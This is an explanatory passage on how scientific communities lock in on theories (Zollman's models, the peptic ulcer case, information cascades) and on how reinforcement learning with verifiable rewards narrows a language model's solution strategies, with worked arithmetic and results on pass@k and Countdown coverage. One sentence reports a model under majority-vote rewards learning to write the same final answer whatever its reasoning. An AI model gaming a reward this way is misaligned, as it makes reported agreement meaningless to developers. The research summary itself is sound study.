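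Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there had been much research on the bacterial theory for Palmer's study to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade or so before his study, and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. The string "acid" appeared in 145. On this evidence, researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

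The theory had declined for several reasons. In the early twentieth century, Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils. Others could not replicate his experiments, and removing every site of infection was neither practical nor safe. In the 1940s surgeons began to cut the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also came to blame stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By 1950 some thought several causes acted together, so the field did not face a simple choice between two theories.

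The counts may omit relevant papers, because the search covered only one language and one database, and 80 of the 186 records it returned had subject labels assigned by software without human review. Radomski and colleagues could not trace how often others cited Palmer, because citation data for the period are sparse. A keyword search also can't show why few people discussed bacteria in those years.

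Even so, the usual account now lacks its main supporting case, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that another will be easy to find. It would have to show a field dropping the better theory mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They point out that fields seldom drop a better theory outright, since some researchers usually hold out and a controversy follows. A flawed study that circulates widely also reaches more people who might notice the flaw. Others had warned about the staining method before 1954, in a paper that Palmer cited.

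The revised history still contains something like lock-in. The first tests of the bacterial theory looked at the wrong microbes and failed, few people kept testing it, and a discoverable cause was missed for decades. But the history no longer supports the claim that less communication would have helped.

In the ulcer case, the prevailing view also led researchers to explain away some of the evidence. They kept finding bacteria in stomachs, both before and after 1954, but took the bacteria to be accidental or a consequence of the ulcer. The doctors in the Bala-Goyal model don't face this problem because they all agree on what a result means, so new evidence about B always counts.

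### Searching among many solutions

The doctors choose between two known options, but researchers often search for a good solution among a huge number that nobody has listed. Lazer and Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007, representing each solution as a string of 0s and 1s. Applied to science, each digit stands for one choice, such as which instrument or method to use, and the string's score reflects how well the choices work together. An agent can change one digit and keep the change if the score rises, or copy a better string from a neighbour in the network.

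Searchers of this kind can get stuck. Suppose that 000 scores 0.5, that 001, 010 and 100 each score 0.3, and that 111 scores 0.9. An agent at 000 will never reach 111 by small improvements, because changing any one digit lowers her score. Unlike the doctors, she is stuck without holding a false belief about anything she has tried. If everyone in the group has copied 000 from her, nobody is left at a string from which 111 is easy to reach.

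Lazer and Friedman found the same trade-off as Zollman, using a very different model. Well-connected groups improved quickly but then got stuck on mediocre solutions, while sparsely connected groups improved more slowly but ended up with better ones.

Mason and Watts ran a similar experiment with people in 2012 and got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 played a game in which they worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Researchers have since given this game to language models. Groups did better than people exploring independently, because good solutions could spread. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slow ones, even though the problem had features that were supposed to favour slow networks. Zollman's review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) lists this experiment among those in which limiting information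 sometimes helped, which does not match what Mason and Watts reported about their networks.

Other experiments do favour slower networks. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Data scientists also competed in groups to solve statistical modelling problems, and could adopt only better solutions. In all 16 competitions, the groups with slower networks found better solutions.

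Much of the conflict may come from how people use the information they receive. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups that followed different rules for copying. When agents copied the highest-scoring person they could see, slow networks did better. When they copied the most common solution among their contacts, fast networks did better. Several people have to adopt a solution before it becomes the most common one, so a single early success does not spread quickly through the group.

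*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) questions the assumption that people use their contacts only for copying. In its simulations, agents can also combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none would have found alone. The simulations compare a network in which every agent is linked to every other with a slower one in which agents stand in a line and are linked only to their neighbours. Slower networks led to better results when agents mainly copied, while highly connected networks did so when agents mainly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working alone.

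The philosopher Jingyi Wu found a way to avoid the danger without removing any links between agents. She simulated pairs of 100-agent communities with the same problem, starting solutions and network. In one community, agents copied the best solution among their neighbours. In the other, they picked at random from the neighbours' solutions that were better than their own. Between rounds of copying, agents in both communities tried to improve their solutions one digit at a time.

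The community that copied the best solution led early on, but the one that copied a merely better solution usually finished with a higher score. Its members spread out over several decent solutions and explored around each before converging. The difference grew with the number of links, because the first community's final score fell sharply in well-connected networks while the second's stayed high.

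Wu's result was weaker when agents copied in every round, because they had no time to explore around a solution before moving on. In mixed communities, agents who copied the best solution did well early and later benefited from what the others discovered. So copying a merely better solution instead of the best one helps the group, but an individual gains more by letting others do it.

### When people hear verdicts without the evidence

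In all these models, people see each other's results or scores. Economists have studied a case in which people see only what others decide. Early agreement can mislead them even though nobody chooses what to test. Zollman gives the example of a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common.

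Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the six marbles the two of them drew are either evenly split or four red and two blue. The fourth person therefore says red. Most people in her position would do the same, so she learned little from the second and third announcements about what those people had drawn, and the fifth person will learn little from hers about her blue marbles. The group can agree on red even if most of the marbles it has drawn are blue.

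These information cascades also occur in the laboratory. According to Zollman's review, groups of real people fail to use all the information their members have, much as the theory predicts. Individuals deviate from the theory, which sometimes helps the group. Someone who ignores the earlier announcements and reports what her own marbles show gives everyone after her new evidence.

Sharing more evidence would help in a cascade. If people showed each other their marbles, they would have all the evidence gathered so far, and the early announcements would no longer hide it. Among the doctors, the problem was that seeing each other's results persuaded everyone to stop producing more. How much a community should share therefore depends on whether it is wasting the evidence it already has or failing to collect new evidence.

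### Diversity holds up better than isolation

There is no general answer to whether more connections help a community find the truth, as Zollman states in his review. The advantage of sparse networks fades when the better option is easy to recognise or the group is large. It can reverse when people explore on their own, collaborate, or copy what is common instead of what is best. Of the human experiments above, the one with the most groups found no advantage for sparse networks. A field would need to know a lot about itself before restricting communication in the hope of making fewer mistakes, and the restriction would slow it down.

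The benefit of transient diversity is much more robust than that of sparse networks. Zollman's review finds it both in models with a few options, such as the two treatments, and in models of search among many solutions, as long as the problem is hard. On easy problems, people find the answer anyway. Despite their doubts about sparse networks, Rosenstock and colleagues agree that transient diversity was necessary in every model they discuss. The evidence still comes mostly from simulations, whose designers chose what the agents could do, but the finding has held up under changes to those choices that undermined the case for sparse networks.

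Diversity also has drawbacks. It delays agreement, and Wu and O'Connor warn that some ways of promoting it can leave a community permanently divided. Exploration is also a public good, since whoever tries an unpromising option bears the burden but everyone shares the benefit. People who weigh only their own prospects will therefore tend to explore too little.

These findings support a narrower version of the first premise. Agreement comes too early when there is too little evidence, however much time has passed. A field may still be settling too soon after ten years of debate if it has only a few weak studies. There is little risk in agreeing within a month of a decisive experiment. The danger is greatest when the rival hypotheses are hard to tell apart and when only the people working on a neglected hypothesis produce evidence about it.

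In the models of search, the harm comes from everyone trying the same thing. If all the doctors thought A was better but two of them kept testing B, the community could still discover its mistake. A field can therefore broadly agree on which hypothesis is most likely and still be able to correct itself, as long as some members keep working on the others.

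## How a reward for correct answers concentrates a model's choices

The second premise of the worry about science is that RLVR concentrates a model's outputs on a few of the options it could produce. This concentration comes mainly from how training turns rewards into changes in probability. The rewards themselves give no obvious reason for it, since every correct answer earns the same amount.

### Two correct routes

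Suppose a model answers a question correctly by route A 60% of the time, correctly by route B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 30%. Suppose also that the model has one adjustable score for each outcome, and that an outcome's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Training repeatedly moves the scores a little in the direction that increases the average reward fastest.

The push on each score then equals the outcome's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.7 and the pushes are:

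- A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18
- B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03
- wrong answers: 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21

A and B both beat the average by 0.3, but A's score rises six times as fast because A is six times as likely. B's score also rises, but its probability falls slightly at first. Probabilities must add up to 1, and A gains all the probability that the wrong answers lose, plus a little of B's.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes. Here that difference is 0.15. If training continues until only 1% of answers are wrong, A reaches about 96% and B drops to about 3%, so A goes from six times as likely as B to about 33 times as likely.

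Sinha and colleagues say that the ratio grows exponentially, but this overstates the growth when rewards are 0 or 1. The push on a correct answer is proportional to the share of answers that are still wrong, so it weakens as the model improves. When errors have dropped to 1%, the push on A has fallen from 0.18 to below 0.01. A's lead keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

The goal of maximising average reward, which they also blame, does not favour A over B. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum, whether it always uses one route or uses them all equally often. A's lead over B grows because of how the training steps change the probabilities. A different rule could multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescale, which would remove the errors and leave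 A six times as likely as B. Researchers have proposed rules of this kind, such as *LAD* (2026), which trains a policy to match a target distribution instead of maximising average reward.

### What sampling adds

A model can write too many different answers for real training to calculate these pushes exactly, so training estimates them from samples. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All correct answers in a group get equal credit, so if five of them use A and one uses B, A gets five times as much credit in total.

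If a model takes route B 10% of the time, the chance of never drawing B in eight samples is 0.9^8, or 43%. If a group without B contains six correct answers by route A and two wrong answers, B's score stays the same, but its probability falls as A's rises.

Sampling can widen an existing gap between two routes to a correct answer, and it can also create a gap between routes that start out equally likely. If eight correct answers come from two equally likely routes, they split four and four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, training reinforces the more frequent route more strongly. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a toy policy that had three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated the probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, it still concentrated the probability on an arbitrary one.

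They compare the process to an urn whose mix of balls shifts towards the colours already drawn. In the classic version, each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour, and the mix can settle at any proportions. Training concentrates choices more strongly, because the expected gap between a common route and a rare one keeps widening.

Once a route's probability is far below one divided by the group size, it almost never appears in a group. A route with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one in 100 groups of eight. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at this point, which is slightly too strong. If training returned to the question 500 times and the route stayed at 0.1%, the model would use it about four times and the dominant route thousands of times.

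In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues prove that a model trained only on its own samples can never learn an answer that it has no chance of writing. In practice, no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so the question is whether training can make a very unlikely answer likely enough to appear. If an answer doesn't appear in 8,192 samples, its probability is below about 0.037%, with 95% confidence, and they argue that the model still won't find such answers after training.

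This second argument is weaker. It relies on an answer's probability growing by at most a factor of e^(2ηTK) when the model learns only from its mistakes, where η is the step size, T the number of tokens in the answer and K the number of updates. Wu and colleagues treat any such factor as negligible, but once ηTK reaches 4, an answer's probability could in principle rise from 0.037% to certainty. Training on other questions can also raise an answer's probability, as in the earlier example of a five-step problem that becomes solvable when each step improves. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, trained models did gain a few answers, though they lost more.

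### From single answers to strategies

A language model produces all its answers from the same billions of parameters rather than keeping a separate score for each, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probability of others. If reinforcing A also made B more likely, the two routes would not compete in the way the example assumes.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured these side effects on correct solutions that the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for competition maths problems. Another model sorted the solutions by method. Reinforcing one solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but it either barely changed or lowered the probability of solutions that used other methods. The example is therefore a fair guide if each route stands for a whole method rather than one exact string of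 tokens.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training with GRPO or either of two related methods will, with high probability, make a model nearly always use the same strategy on a given question. The proof assumes certain relations between the learning rate and answer length, which they say hold in standard training. It also predicts that the concentration happens early, in fewer updates than there are tokens in an answer.

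The two-route example covers a single question, but models train on thousands, and some may be solvable only by route B. Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, rewards for B on those questions could keep it available on the one in the example.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_trained / p_start) over the answers that the trained model writes, where p_trained and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting version give an answer.

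The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times a factor of exp(reward/β). This factor is exp(0), or 1, for wrong answers and exp(1/β) for all correct answers. The table compares this ideal policy with the result of the small steps described above.

| | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
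| Ideal solution, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Ideal solution, β = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Ideal solution, β = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Small steps without a penalty, until errors reach 1% | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In every ideal solution, A is still six times as likely as B, and B is more likely than at the start. Wu and colleagues show that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. If the penalty is exactly zero, every mix of A and B is equally good.

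GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when correct answers earn equal rewards, weakening the KL penalty never helps a rare one catch up. If B had started at one in 10,000, A would be 6,000 times as likely as B both before and after training. The ideal solution only preserves the existing imbalance in this case, so the paper's title fits unequal rewards better.

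Even a checker that gives only 0 or 1 can produce unequal average rewards. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time when it tries A and 80% when it tries B, and training can change how often it tries each route but not how well it carries them out. The ideal solution then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 2.7. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1 according to *ARMOR* (2026), the factor has 44 digits, and the model almost never tries B. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when the gap in reward is large enough relative to β, almost all the probability goes to the best strategy. If training can also make the model better at B, the gap shrinks.

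Real training can lose B even when rewards are equal, because the model learns only from the answers it samples. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified case in which a model draws one batch of answers and training then finds the ideal solution, treating any correct answer outside the batch as earning nothing. They prove that answers that were likelier at the start are more likely to gain probability. If eight samples all miss B but include A, the ideal solution at β = 1 cuts B from 10% to 5%, whereas B would have risen to 12% if it had been rewarded. At β = 0.1, B falls to less than one in 100,000. Actual training moves in small steps and draws new samples each time, so missing B once lowers its probability much less.

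Gai and colleagues find that if the batch includes every correct answer, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They call this a second bias because more likely answers gain more, but the ratios between correct answers stay the same.

A weak penalty also does little to stop a model from dropping a route. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy falls short of the best achievable balance by exactly β times its KL divergence from the ideal solution. That divergence is about 0.15 for a model that drops B and always uses A, so the shortfall at β = 0.001 is 0.00015. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point gains 0.01, about 65 times as much.

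Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the usual penalty itself narrows the policy, because it averages over the answers that the trained model still writes. They prefer to average over the starting model's answers, so that the penalty becomes very large when the trained model drops one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this alternative can also lead to a concentrated solution. In the table's exact solution, B never becomes rarer relative to A, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues on the usual penalty. But that solution describes training that has reached its optimum, while Li and colleagues are partly concerned with real runs, which may stop far from the optimum.

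### When the rare answer is the right one

The same arithmetic can favour a minority answer. Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer 70% of the time, the correct answer 5% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 25%. The average reward is 0.05. The push on the correct answer is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, and the push on the popular wrong answer is 0.7 × (−0.05), or −0.035. Training with a reliable checker therefore makes the rare correct answer more likely and the popular wrong answer less likely.

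GRPO gives a correct answer more credit when correct answers are rarer in its group. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets about seven times as much credit as each correct answer in a group with seven correct answers.

The reward can reinforce the correct answer only if the model writes it. If the model does so 5% of the time, the correct answer appears in only 34% of groups of eight. In the other 66%, every answer fails, so neither the correct answer nor the popular wrong one becomes more likely. With groups of 64, the correct answer appears in 96%.

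In this case, training can make a model's answers more varied for a time. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the ideal solution gives the correct answer 28% of the time, the popular wrong one 53% and the others 19%, a more even spread than at the start. With a weaker penalty, the variety disappears because the model has learned to give the correct answer almost every time.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

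A reliable checker needs an answer key or some other test of correctness. For questions that have neither, some researchers have tried rewarding a model for consistency. The model answers each question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1.

In the last example, the popular wrong answer would almost always win the vote, so the average reward would be about 0.7. The push on the wrong answer would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the push on the correct answer would be 0.05 × (−0.7) = −0.035. The correct answer would become rarer because it is in the minority.

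He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a policy trained this way converges on the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. The model therefore becomes more reliable if that answer is right, but ends up giving the wrong answer every time if it isn't.

They trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems with each kind of reward. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the majority-trained model gave the same answer to a problem more and more often, while its accuracy on three maths competitions fell. Adjusting the settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

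One problem is that a model can easily make its answers agree without reasoning better. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the model learns to write the same final answer whatever reasoning comes before it. The shortcut changes only a few tokens, so a penalty for diverging from the starting model does little to discourage it.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for answers that the model itself gave a high probability. Its top answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training mostly raised the probability of what the model already favoured.

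The effects on other problems were less predictable. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the best-rewarded answer was usually wrong, it began to solve two problems outside the training set. A model trained with such a reward could therefore improve overall and still lose correct minority answers on its training questions.

### How this compares with the community of doctors

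Zollman's doctors and a model in training can both stop trying an option that works, though through different processes. Once they stop, they produce no further evidence about that option.

The first difference is that a doctor whose credence in B is 0.1 never tries it, while a model that gives route B a 10% probability still tries it in about a tenth of its samples. The model therefore does some of the exploring that the doctors don't, though it does less as B becomes less likely. But it has no counterpart to the optimistic doctor who keeps trying B after everyone else has stopped, because all eight samples come from the same policy.

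The evidence also differs between the two cases. The doctors abandon the better treatment because of unlucky results, but a reliable checker doesn't mark a correct answer wrong by chance. The model can still make a mistake while carrying out route B, but in the two-route example every use of B earns the full reward. B still declines because the model uses it less often than A.

The doctors' credence in B cannot decline in that way, because successes with A leave it unchanged. In a model, the options compete for a fixed total of probability, so one can become less likely without ever failing, because another succeeds more often. Drawing more samples makes B more likely to appear, but it does not remove this competition.

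Lock-in also has different consequences for doctors and models. Doctors who settle on A give their patients a worse treatment without finding out. A model that settles on route A still gets the question right, so losing route B matters only if some other problem needs it. If the model is stuck on a wrong answer, it fails the check every time, which shows developers that something is missing.

Developers can also undo the training, because they usually keep the starting model. They can sample it again to look for lost routes to an answer, or retrain it with larger groups of samples or a different training rule. Scientists can retest an abandoned theory, but they cannot restore the beliefs their field held before a misleading result.

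Majority-vote rewards remove the main safeguard in this comparison, the reliable checker. They resemble the marble game, where later announcements add little information to the first few. The first vote reflects what the model learned from its training text and other earlier training, and later votes reward it for repeating that verdict without adding evidence about whether it is true.

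## What trained models stop trying on checkable problems

From the example of two correct routes, we would expect RLVR to make a model more reliable and less varied. Researchers have tested this on problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing models before, during and after training. In most of these comparisons, the models became less varied, but how much depended heavily on how long RLVR ran and what training came before it.

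### Solving fewer problems in many attempts

Yue and colleagues, who started the debate, found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

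A base model might reach some correct answers by luck, after reasoning that makes no sense, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 school-level problems that each model solved least often. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had done so for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a wrong program almost never passes every test.

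The base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming tasks, after training the model failed four tasks it had solved before and solved one it had previously failed.

Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear, until its output was as random as the base model's. With many attempts at each problem, it still solved fewer problems than the base model, so less random sampling doesn't fully explain the loss.

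They then followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled and pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points while pass@256 fell 4.4. Yue and colleagues also compared the 150-step model with models trained by five other methods, and three of those five scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. So a short run gave most of the benefit with little or no loss, and most of the narrowing came from further training.

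### Training on problems already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this timing to which problems receive the updates. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its true success rate is close to that, it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, and it can still narrow the range of the model's answers, including its answers to other problems.

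A 7-billion-parameter maths model was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. By the end, the share of problems it got right in at least seven of eight attempts had risen from 16% to 64%, so most of the training went to problems it had nearly mastered. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 37.3% to 37.7%, but cut the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 75.2% to 70.6%.

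Yuan and colleagues argue that this loss hides real gains. On three tests that the model had not trained on, the base model failed 265 of 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem may get one correct answer in one set of 256 samples and none in the next. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why losses outnumber gains by four to one. Chance could explain many of the gains, since only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct answers after training. By comparison, 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training.

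Better evidence of hidden gains comes from an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but their training rule gives each wrong answer a score of −1, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. The trained model had a higher pass@256 than the base model on both of the harder tests. When they trained only on problems the model already solved more often, pass@256 tended to fall.

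RLVR can thus expand the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts, contrary to the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues' results. But after standard training, the model solved 114 fewer of the 976 problems. The experiments also used only one model and one set of training problems.

### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Pass@k doesn't detect when a model loses alternative solutions to a problem it still solves. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured this loss with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, counting trivial reorderings as the same, so they could measure solution coverage exactly.

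They trained a base model with 3 billion parameters using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common reinforcement learning method, and saved copies along the way. Each copy then made 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
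| 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage more than tripled in the first 50 steps and then fell by two thirds. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose less than sixfold, although the paper's text reports a more than fiftyfold gain. Both accuracy and coverage fell over the last 125 steps.

The early rise complicates any comparison with the base model. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so some of the early training taught it to write answers the checker could read. The base model's 9.7% coverage therefore probably understates how many solutions it could find, and the final model's coverage was still slightly higher. The run does show that continued training narrowed a model that had already learned the format.

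A second run avoids much of this problem because it started from a model that could already follow instructions. Zhou and Li tested public copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that someone else had trained on Countdown with GRPO. Between training steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

Coverage could fall just because a model stops solving some puzzles. In the PPO run, the model solved 33 puzzles at step 50 that it no longer solved at step 275, and it solved no new ones. But at step 275 it never wrote a readable final answer to those 33, so formatting may account for some of the loss. The 58 puzzles that it solved at both steps are better evidence. On these, its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, while its coverage of the solutions fell by about half, from 56.4% to 28.6%.

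### Starting a route and finishing it

Zhou and Li group solutions by their first number and operation, so both solutions for 24 above belong to the route that starts with "4 ×". They call the probability of starting a route "access" and the probability of finishing it correctly once started "execution". Multiplying the two gives the probability of solving a puzzle by that route. A model that starts with "4 ×" in 2% of its attempts and finishes half of those correctly solves the puzzle this way 1% of the time. Training could remove the route by reducing either probability.

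To separate the two, they started a route for the model with words such as "Let me try: 4 ×" and let the model continue. At step 275, the model completed a chosen route in 1.8% of attempts without this help and in 21.2% with it.

Some increase was inevitable, since the model no longer had to choose the route itself. But its 21.2% success rate was about three times the 7.0% expected from picking the remaining steps at random, and nearly twice the 11.3% it achieved at training step 50 with the same help, so training had improved its ability to finish these routes. It still failed in almost four out of five attempts from a start that could have led to a solution.

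These routes included some that the model had never favoured. Zhou and Li also looked at 28 routes that the model started in at least 5% of attempts at step 50, but not once in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the first number and operation, the model could still finish these routes as well as before, completing them 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50.

The trained model can't always finish a neglected route when given the start. A test on a separate set of puzzles covered 276 routes that the model never started, whether or not it had used them earlier. Given the start, it completed only 8.7% of them. A model seems to remain able to use routes it once used regularly, but many of the others were probably never within its ability.

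Zhou and Li also measured how training changed the probability of 1,530 correct solutions written by their program. Between steps 25 and 275, the probability of each token in the opening, before the first operation, fell by a factor of about 90 on average, while the probability of each later token fell by a factor of about 1.3. This contrast, which they stress, exaggerates the difference because the opening contains far fewer tokens than the rest. The opening as a whole became about 5,000 times less likely, and the rest about 20 times less likely. On a logarithmic scale, the opening accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall.

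The Countdown results show a large loss of willingness but little loss of ability, if willingness means how often a model starts a route unprompted and ability means how often it can finish one. The trained model rarely tries some routes that it could still finish if someone suggested them. Pass@k can't distinguish this from a loss of ability, since either way the model fails to find the answer on its own.

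### Recovering the abandoned routes

If the model can still finish a route, someone who wants more variety has to get it to start. Zhou and Li tried several ways to do this with the step-275 model, on 100 puzzles with 64 attempts each:

| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
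| Blend some layers with the step-50 model | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the model for a different method barely helped, so users could not have recovered the missing solutions that way. However, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a single puzzle may follow such requests poorly, and a larger general-purpose model could respond better.

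Zhou and Li got better results by averaging the parameters in layers 20 to 28 of the late model with those of the step-50 copy. This raised coverage by 37% without a measurable loss of accuracy. As with restoring a starting model, the developer must have kept the earlier copy, but does not have to give up the later training. Taking half the attempts from the earlier copy recovered more solutions but lowered average accuracy, because that copy is usually wrong.

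The sampling method also affects how narrow a model appears. The usual settings in these tests excluded the least likely tokens that together made up 10% of the probability, so a route that began with one of those tokens could not appear, however many attempts the model made. In another test, Zhou and Li replaced this cutoff with one that excluded only tokens far less likely than the top one, and raised the temperature to 2.0. Coverage rose from 10.8% to 19.4%, while pass@1 fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. The model could therefore still produce some of the routes that had seemed lost, though coverage remained far below the 33.7% of step 50.

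### From puzzles to mathematical approaches

In Countdown, the first step nearly determines the solution, since only a few more tokens follow it. Solutions to ordinary maths problems are much longer, and nobody can list them all, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a solution as a stand-in for the choice of approach.

In one problem, a man meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and had 110 left. A solver can work backwards from 110 or write an equation with last year's number as x. A base model with 7 billion parameters worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. Its RLVR-trained version never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them.

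Across six sets of maths problems, RLVR reduced the spread of first calculations, measured by entropy, by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@64 hardly changed in either. When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that only the base model had found, it reached the correct answer 85% of the time on school-level problems and 71% on competition problems.

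Solutions that start with different calculations can still take the same approach, and standard measures of variety can also count surface differences as different approaches. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three solutions to one problem. Two use the same formula but different algebra, while the third uses another idea in similar notation. Measures based on wording or on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, rated the two solutions with the same idea as more different than a pair with different ideas.

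Lee and colleagues counted two solutions as different approaches only if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different view of it, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. They had a language model sort correct solutions by these criteria. To check its sorting, they asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees to judge 80 pairs of solutions, two people per pair. The two people agreed on 80% of pairs, and the model matched the final human labels on 85%.

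They then counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions to the same problem. RLVR reduced the average number of approaches from 2.30 to 1.79 in a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 1.96 to 1.76 in one with 7 billion. Every other RLVR-trained version also averaged fewer approaches than its base model, including those trained with extra rewards for varied wording or equations. Because the counts include only correct solutions, the decline cannot be explained by the models giving fewer wrong answers.

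On a separate set of olympiad problems, the same training raised pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4% in the smaller model and from 66.5% to 71.7% in the larger one. So a model can solve more problems when given many attempts while using fewer approaches on the problems it solves.

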